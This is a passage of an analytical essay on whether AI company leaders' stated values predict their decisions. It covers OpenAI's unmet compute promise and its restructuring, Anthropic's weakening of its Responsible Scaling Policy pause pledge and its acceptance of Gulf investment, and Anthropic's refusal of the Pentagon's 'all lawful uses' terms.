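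The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and the company kept buying more. If its total computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. Even so, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

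Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it and moved its work to other groups. Leike also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and at times struggled to get computing power. He thought the company should spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and the effects of its models on society. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

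The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* describes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever as leaving with warnings that growth was crowding out safety. That description fits Leike, but Sutskever said in his public farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, whatever he thought privately. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit papers at the time included a threat to take away shares departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known of it, and OpenAI withdrew it. Leike therefore appeared to be risking his shares when he criticised OpenAI, which makes his criticism better evidence than an ordinary complaint, though he soon went to work for a competitor.

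A broken public promise about a safety budget is stronger evidence of a leader's values than the budget's size, which is a poor test. Altman had endorsed the research, no government blocked it, and OpenAI had the computing power but gave other uses priority.

### The attempt to end non-profit control

OpenAI began to reconsider its structure after Altman's return. Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025) attributes this to his dismissal and the soaring cost of running ChatGPT. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that his dismissal and reappointment started the effort. If so, the board's decision to dismiss Altman, its one serious use of its power, led to an attempt to remove that power.

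OpenAI published its plan to restructure in December 2024. A public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, and the non-profit would hold shares in it and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors, at the scale of capital it now needed, wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It had estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but now compared itself with companies investing hundreds of billions.

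Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, saw "red flags" in the change, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He feared that a well-funded charity alongside the corporation would leave it free to become a normal company. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to demand an explanation. It argued that Altman had told Congress in 2023 that OpenAI's governance safeguards were important to its mission, but that a year later the company treated them as obstacles to it.

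In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that would have ended the non-profit's control. In a statement published by OpenAI (2025), Taylor said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice attributes the decision more directly to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. Both had authority over OpenAI because it was a charity. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity.

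Altman's letter to employees, published with the statement, opened, "OpenAI is not a normal company and never will be." He wrote that serving everyone "currently requires hundreds of billions of dollars and may eventually require trillions". The new plan still ended the profit cap. Altman wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AGI companies.

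That is a reasonable argument about sharing the gains, since a company with strong rivals is less likely to earn enough for the cap to matter. But OpenAI had also given a safety reason for the cap. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote for OpenAI in February 2023, said the cap was meant to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. More rivals make that incentive stronger, and Altman does not address this in his letter.

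The investors' behaviour weakens the case that OpenAI needed its whole original plan to raise money. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reported Altman saying that the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". The Decoder (2025) reported, citing Altman, that the Japanese investor SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion. Investors did insist on a simpler structure. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that SoftBank's approval of $22.5 billion depended on OpenAI completing its restructuring. The need for money explains why OpenAI removed the profit cap, but not why its leaders first tried to end the non-profit's control as well, since investors provided the money without that change. The leaders may have misjudged the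 investors, or they may have wanted to make sure that no board could fire Altman again, as the board did in November 2023.

### What the Foundation gave up and kept

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new corporation, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The table compares the structures and gives OpenAI's own estimates of the money it needed.

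| Structure | Who could profit | Who controlled the business | Money OpenAI expected to need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit, 2015 | Nobody | The non-profit's board | A small part of $1 billion in the first few years |
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | Investors and staff up to a cap, then the non-profit | The non-profit's board | About $10 billion |
| Plan of December 2024 | Shareholders, without a cap | The corporation | More than it had imagined |
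| Recapitalised company, October 2025 | Shareholders, without a cap; 26% belongs to the Foundation | A board that the Foundation appoints | Hundreds of billions, perhaps trillions |

The Foundation exchanged a claim on everything the company paid out above the cap for a 26% share of all payouts. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps allowed investors and staff to take $500 billion before the Foundation received anything. If the company paid out $400 billion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the old terms and would receive $104 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $5 trillion, the Foundation would have received $4.5 trillion under the old terms and would now receive $1.3 trillion. In this example, the old terms are better for the Foundation if payouts exceed about $676 billion.

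The Foundation also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make up part of the difference. But the Foundation still gave up the most if OpenAI becomes enormously successful, the case OpenAI had designed the cap for. In 2019 the company expected that success would bring in "orders of magnitude" more than it would owe investors and staff. If that expectation was right, the exchange was a bad one for the charity, unless the old terms would have prevented the company from raising the money it needed to succeed.

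The Foundation did better on control. A special class of shares, Class N, gives it power over the corporation's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the corporation to get the Foundation's written approval before changing its stated mission, selling its main assets or, with exceptions for some acquisitions, creating other shares that carry votes for directors. When deciding safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The safety committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it.

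These powers exceed what the December 2024 plan would have left the Foundation, but its board can surrender the Class N shares. It must notify California's attorney general 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or a cut in the shares' rights, which gives him time to go to court but no veto. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic named Weissman, who called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The old board tried to do so once, in 2023, and failed. Most of the Foundation's directors now also sit on the company's board, so they would have to overrule their own decisions.

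According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, roughly 0.02% of that value. The recapitalisation had happened only two months earlier, and Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, had announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to protection against AI's risks, so grants in later years will be a fairer measure of the Foundation's giving.

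Critics have also followed changes to the wording of OpenAI's mission. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that it had cut the statement from several sentences to one in 2024. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's founding statement as wanting AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the copy on OpenAI's website omits "safely". These edits fit the critics' view of the company's priorities, but they are weak evidence for it, because the rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety matters is more important than whether the statement includes the word "safely".

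The Charter's most demanding promise has faded in a similar way. California requires the corporation to publish the Charter, and Delaware requires it to use the Charter's principles. But none of the five principles in Altman's *Our principles* (2026) commits OpenAI to stop competing. He expects only "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI developers before going further. Altman also wrote that OpenAI was "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" because it believed in universal prosperity. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interprets the principles as a justification for decisions the company had already made. The timing supports that interpretation for the spending on computing, which came years before the principle.

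One later decision counts somewhat in Altman's favour. According to the Israeli news site ynet (2026), he said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it was the wrong moment given the work that safety required. OpenAI had filed for the sale in June. But the delay cost OpenAI little if private investors were still willing to fund it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

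Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity he had funded with $38 million into a business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that no binding agreement had obliged it to remain purely a non-profit and that advanced AI needed far more money than donors would give, as International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reported. Musk's own history makes him a less convincing defender of the non-profit ideal. By early 2018 he had proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and he now owns a competitor.

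On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took about two hours to find unanimously that Elon Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), so OpenAI won without any finding on whether its leaders had broken a promise.

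The two attorneys general had achieved more than Musk by relying on the same founding purpose. They could enforce it because the founders had written it into a charity's legal documents, and they acted before the deal closed. Musk, as a private donor, had to show that he had sued in time. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. xAI's appeal there that summer concerns a separate trade secrets case. Unless the Ninth Circuit revives Musk's claims, no court will decide in his case whether the founders' 2015 promise bound them.

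## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its acceptance of Gulf money

Dario Amodei and Anthropic's other six founders worked at OpenAI when it created its capped-profit company in 2019, and began to leave at the end of 2020. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they objected to selling the technology, and pointed out that he had helped build and commercialise GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. He said they had disagreed about how to do these things, and that it was more productive to pursue one's own vision than to argue with someone else's. By then Anthropic had taken billions from Amazon and Google, so he had a reason to play down any objection to commerce.

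Anthropic's founders consider powerful AI dangerous but believe it is coming whether or not they build it. They argue that safety-minded developers should be among the leaders, because researchers can do some safety work only on the most capable models, and because a company at the frontier can set an example for its rivals and advise governments with some authority. Anthropic set out most of this argument in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it called its strategy "a calculated bet".

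The standard objection is that another well-funded laboratory speeds up the race. It bids for the same researchers and chips, and it gives its rivals a reason to release sooner. If every company says that the technology is coming anyway, they help bring it about. Anthropic replies that it adds little to the pace compared with what it can do for safety as a leading developer. *Core Views* offered some evidence of restraint. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic probably gave up an early lead by holding Claude back, so the decision is decent evidence that the founders meant what they said, but it did not slow the other companies. In March 2024 Anthropic released a model that it said beat its peers on most common tests.

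Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, so the dispute remains open. The argument matters for forecasting because, if safety depends on careful people being at the frontier, almost anything that keeps the company there can look like a contribution to safety.

### The promise of 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous their capabilities were and set the safeguards required at each level. It modeled these levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 protections if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with biological weapons, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without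 human help.

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements. It would test a model each time the model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic aimed to set the test threshold a factor of six below the level it considered dangerous, so that a model just under the threshold at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level. If a model reached the threshold before the stronger protections were ready, Anthropic had to stop training.

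Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". It wrote in a footnote that the fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It could loosen the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. But the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the pledge never bound the company as a contract would.

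### How later versions changed it

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, kept the pause in training. But a new footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the total risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. The new footnote nearly reversed the one from 2023, sixteen months before the change that made headlines.

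The same version extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also dropped the fixed sixfold margin, because Anthropic thought the science of testing could not support so precise a figure. Anthropic disclosed that, under the first version, it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. Few companies report such small breaches of their own rules, and the disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, though part of its remedy was to loosen the rules.

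Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March it dropped its general promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater threat. It activated ASL-3 for the first time that month, having met the standard partly by improving its safeguards and partly by narrowing the standard.

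Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general duty to pause. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter measures were in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Version | When Anthropic must hold back | What a careless rival changes |
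|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever the safeguards for the next level are not ready | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Whenever neither the required safeguards nor equivalent interim measures are in place | Anthropic may lower the required safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | When it has a clear lead in "highly capable" models, or when every competitor with such models has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match | Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it is clearly ahead |

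A "highly capable" model here is one that could, for example, compress two years of AI progress into one. The new rules leave a large gap because they don't require Anthropic to wait if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic itself said that roughly this situation was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic promised more disclosure in place of the pause. It would publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it described as "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models. Outside experts would have to review a report if it covered highly capable models and Anthropic had cut a lot from the public version. If the case for going ahead depended heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the Trust would both have to approve. An April revision gave the Trust a say in choosing the reviewers. Another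 that month clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought fit, but every company has that freedom, so a forecaster can learn very little from it.

### A broken promise or a bad one

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. The first was that test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. The second was that the US government had turned away from regulation and towards competitiveness. The third was that a single company might not be able to provide the protections needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels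 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

Anthropic's leaders put more weight on competition. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company had cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defended the new policy as more flexible than tying the company "to the mast". Semafor also reported that Amodei and Hassabis had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

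This is a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose each of five companies adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that four points would remain if it stopped, but if all five continue for that reason, all five points remain. Anthropic also argues that a careful company that stops may make things worse by leaving careless ones to set the pace. That is plausible, but few companies think of themselves as careless, so a careless company could make the same argument.

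thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had read an early draft. He told Time that the change was more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

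Some defenders doubted that Anthropic had ever promised to pause even if its rivals did not. Readers debated this in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One pointed out that an earlier essay on such commitments had discussed escape clauses and relied mainly on government action. Another replied that it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as void whenever rivals did not delay.

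Anthropic's own words from 2023 support the critics. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to a British government initiative, described the RSP as rules "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the pause perhaps their most notable aspect. Defenders have a stronger case when they say the promise was unwise. But rivals were racing in 2023 too, and Anthropic had considered and rejected that excuse. The ambiguity of the tests and the change in politics were more of a surprise, but neither required Anthropic to give up the pause. It could have kept the pledge and let the board suspend it openly when the time came.

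Under the rules in force since 2025, Anthropic expected some of the next thresholds to require protection against theft by foreign states, which it did not think it could achieve alone. One of those thresholds was the ability to speed up AI research dramatically. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later it removed its pledge to pause. The Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum in their dispute that same week, but METR had already seen a draft of the new rules, so the rewrite had probably begun before the ultimatum.

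The pledge had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it developed better filters against requests for help with weapons because the policy required them, and it applied ASL-3 as a precaution before it was sure its models needed it. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight. Anthropic says the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost to the business. It changed the pledge before keeping it became very expensive.

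### Investment from the Gulf

Amodei had already made a similar argument about money. On 20 July 2025 he told employees in a Slack message, later obtained by WIRED, that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes his estimate that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and reports his view that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He accepted that the investment would enrich "dictators", but thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was, unfortunately, a difficult principle to run a business on. The American Bazaar quotes him as adding, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are."

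Critics contrasted Amodei's memo with what he had written nine months earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* recalls his argument that democracies should "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". According to CNBC, Anthropic had also turned down Saudi money on national security grounds in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in the company. A fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi bought the largest part of that stake, and the proceeds went to FTX's creditors. Turning the Saudis away therefore cost Anthropic little, and the company was not refusing Gulf money in general.

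According to WIRED, Amodei distinguished between taking investment from the Gulf and building large data centres there. He thought data centres would give authoritarian governments a hold over the technology itself, and he had opposed rivals' plans to build them in the region. He wanted purely financial investment that gave the investors no control, though he admitted that Anthropic's hope of more money later could give them some influence. He expected people to accuse him of hypocrisy, and answered that a company can argue for a rule that binds everyone and, if the rule fails, reluctantly do what the others are doing. Seven months later Anthropic justified version 3.0 in much the same way.

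Anthropic listed Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, among the investors when it raised $13 billion in September 2025. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed technology investor, helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026, and the Qatari fund took part again. Anthropic did not say how much either had invested. It announced that round twelve days before it dropped its pledge to pause in version 3.0, so a shortage of cash is a poor explanation for the change. Fear of falling behind is a better one, because Anthropic would have lost its position by pausing even if it had enough money.

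The memo is more candid than most corporate statements, partly because Amodei wrote it for employees. He named the principle he was giving up and what he hoped to get for it. To his credit, he gave his reasons before the money arrived, although only once he needed it. The investment is still a compromise, but his candour makes his next decision easier to predict, because readers of the memo could learn in July 2025 that he gave up principles when keeping them threatened Anthropic's place at the frontier.

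### Customers under Chinese control

Anthropic also gave up some revenue by tightening its limits on Chinese customers. It already barred users in China, but companies there could still buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 5 September 2025, three days after announcing the funding round that included the Qatari fund, it cut off any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries where it does not sell. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In February 2026 Amodei put the figure at "several hundred million dollars".

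Both figures come from the company, without accounts or an outside check to support them. Amodei gave his in a statement on the Pentagon dispute, when he had an incentive to show how much Anthropic had sacrificed for American security. It is also unclear whether the figures refer to sales already made or to sales it might have made later. If the loss was $300 million a year, it was about 6% of Anthropic's revenue at the time, which was running at about $5 billion a year. A growing company would notice a loss of that size but could survive it. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $300 million in less than two days.

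The cut-off also served other purposes. Amodei had long argued for limits on the export of advanced chips to China, and selling Anthropic's best models to Chinese groups would have undermined his case. Anthropic also feared that these customers would use Claude's answers to train competing models, so the ban protected its own business. It could also expect some goodwill in Washington. These benefits make the decision weaker evidence of principle than the lost revenue alone suggests. Still, no law required a cut-off this broad, and no one looking only at sales would have expected it.

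The two September decisions are less contradictory than they look, because Amodei objects more to authoritarian states gaining control of powerful AI than to their profiting from it. Anthropic cut off Chinese-owned firms to keep the technology from them, while Qatar bought a share of the profits by investing. The distinction is coherent, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because the stricter rule applied to customers it could afford to lose.

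### What a forecaster would have got right in 2023

Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's founders, spoke at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical on AI. He said that every frontier lab, including Anthropic, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (Olah, 2026, *Address by Christopher Olah*). He listed the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, and "pride and ambition". He said these incentives will always influence people in the labs, however sincere they are, so the world needs critics whom the incentives cannot influence.

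Futurism's *Eating and Having Cake* responded by criticizing Anthropic for building technology that it calls dangerous while sending delegations to ask for more oversight. The speech required little sacrifice from Anthropic and suited its image as the thoughtful company, so it is weak evidence of virtue. But its description of how AI companies behave fits what Anthropic had done over the previous year. The speech is also a reason not to rely on leaders' stated values, since Olah doesn't exempt his own company.

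In late 2023, a forecaster who had read everything Amodei had said and signed, but knew nothing about Anthropic's finances, would have correctly expected the company to stay at the frontier, put stronger protections on its models as they became more dangerous, and keep its technology away from China. Amodei had told the US Senate that July that America should protect its lead and keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. The forecaster would have wrongly expected Anthropic to keep its pause pledge whatever its rivals did, because the company had explicitly said it would. She would have had little evidence about Gulf money, but would probably have guessed that Anthropic would refuse it.

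A second forecaster, who looked only at incentives, would have expected Anthropic to take the Gulf money and drop the pause. She would probably have failed to predict the breadth of the Chinese cut-off, and perhaps the decision to apply ASL-3 before the tests required it. On this record, Amodei's stated values improved forecasts of decisions that cost the company a few per cent of its revenue, but made forecasts worse when its place at the frontier was at stake. This pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on a handful of decisions that attracted attention.

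A more careful reader of Amodei might have done better than either forecaster. She could have predicted nearly everything by treating the founders' belief in being at the frontier as their main principle and the pause as subordinate to it. But that principle recommends the same decisions as the commercial incentive to stay ahead, so her success wouldn't show that values influenced them. Version 3.0 contains one promise that could help distinguish the principle from the incentive, a duty to delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead in highly capable models. Like OpenAI's promise to stop competing, it depends on the company's own judgement of whether the conditions have been met.

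## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In the week that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Amodei refused to let the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use Claude for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon had told him the deadline and the consequences of refusing, so we can judge his choice by what he knew at the time, and not only by how it turned out.

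### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the government disputed very little of it. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It had also cleared the company to support classified projects after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

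Anthropic set looser rules for the Pentagon than for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the rules allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and could not change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had it.

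In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon insisted on a new clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause in every Pentagon AI contract, so any later concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to a general policy.

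Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

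Amodei (2026) refused publicly on 26 February, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March and was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) told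 customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes.

### Surveillance and weapons

Amodei defended the two limits with different arguments. He objects to mass domestic surveillance because he thinks it is incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but powerful AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for millions of people. Amodei thinks the law has not caught up with this technology, so an "all lawful uses" clause would allow such surveillance.

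His objection to fully autonomous weapons depends mainly on how reliable AI is now. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models make too many mistakes to be trusted with them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but he says it did not accept. He also argued that these weapons need oversight that does not yet exist, because they lack the judgement of trained troops. This objection is not only about engineering, but better engineering and rules together would answer it.

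Amodei supports foreign intelligence work and calls partly autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracies, so anyone who assumed he opposed military AI would predict his decisions badly. If Anthropic's models become reliable enough and the Pentagon adopts safeguards he accepts, he could drop the limit on weapons without contradicting his own reasoning. The limit on surveillance should last longer, because more capable models worsen the danger he describes and only a change in the law would remove his reason for the limit.

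### Whether a supplier may set the limits

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in either of the uses that Amodei wanted to forbid, mass surveillance of Americans (which Parnell called illegal) and weapons that operate without human involvement (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). But Parnell objected to any company dictating terms for the military's operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, accused Amodei of having a "God-complex" and of wanting to control the armed forces himself.

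A serious argument lies behind the insults. Voters and courts can hold elected officials to account for how the country fights, but not the head of a software company. If every supplier attached its own conditions, commanders would have to learn each supplier's ethics before using its product, and might end up arguing over a vague term such as "mass surveillance" in the middle of a crisis. The military's reliance on Claude made this more worrying. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes the moment when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access would mean.

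One conversation in early December seems to have convinced Michael that the danger was real. He asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles heading for the United States and Claude able to help stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the answer outraged him. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the company's red lines. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the two sides gave very different accounts of the discussion. If Michael's account is right, Anthropic meant the offer as flexibility, but no commander would want to depend on such a call during a missile attack.

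Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company isn't commanding anyone when it declines to sell something for a particular use. The Pentagon could buy from other vendors, and Hegseth himself said it had many. A manufacturer also isn't making policy when it warns customers against untested uses of its product. This comparison fits the limit on weapons well, since Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails.

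The reply is weaker for surveillance, where Amodei refused to help the government do something legal because he thought Congress should have forbidden it. The Pentagon's complaint about private companies making public policy is somewhat persuasive here. But Parnell's assurance doesn't settle the matter, because he and Amodei may mean different things by "mass surveillance". If Parnell thinks the term excludes analyzing records that the government has bought, he could sincerely call mass surveillance illegal and still want the use that Amodei feared.

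The Pentagon's argument, even if accepted in full, justifies only ending the contract, which Amodei had offered to help do. It does not by itself justify punishing the company's other business. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, said the Pentagon was handling the matter unprofessionally and should have listened to a supplier that was turning down business because it feared the consequences. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted Congress to write binding rules for AI in national security. Such rules would address both the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives and Amodei's complaint about outdated law.

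### What Amodei wrote in private

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. The court released the emails on 30 June 2026, so readers can compare what Amodei told the Pentagon with what he told the public. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, described the exchange as tense but found that Amodei consistently ruled out the same two uses. Lin thought both sides negotiated respectfully.

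His tone and emphasis did vary. On 15 January he told Michael that his proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise. He argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which makes surveillance look like a technical problem too. But he also told Michael that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and his public statement put that argument first. The change of emphasis is not a sign of bad faith, because negotiators naturally stress the reasons the other side will find least offensive.

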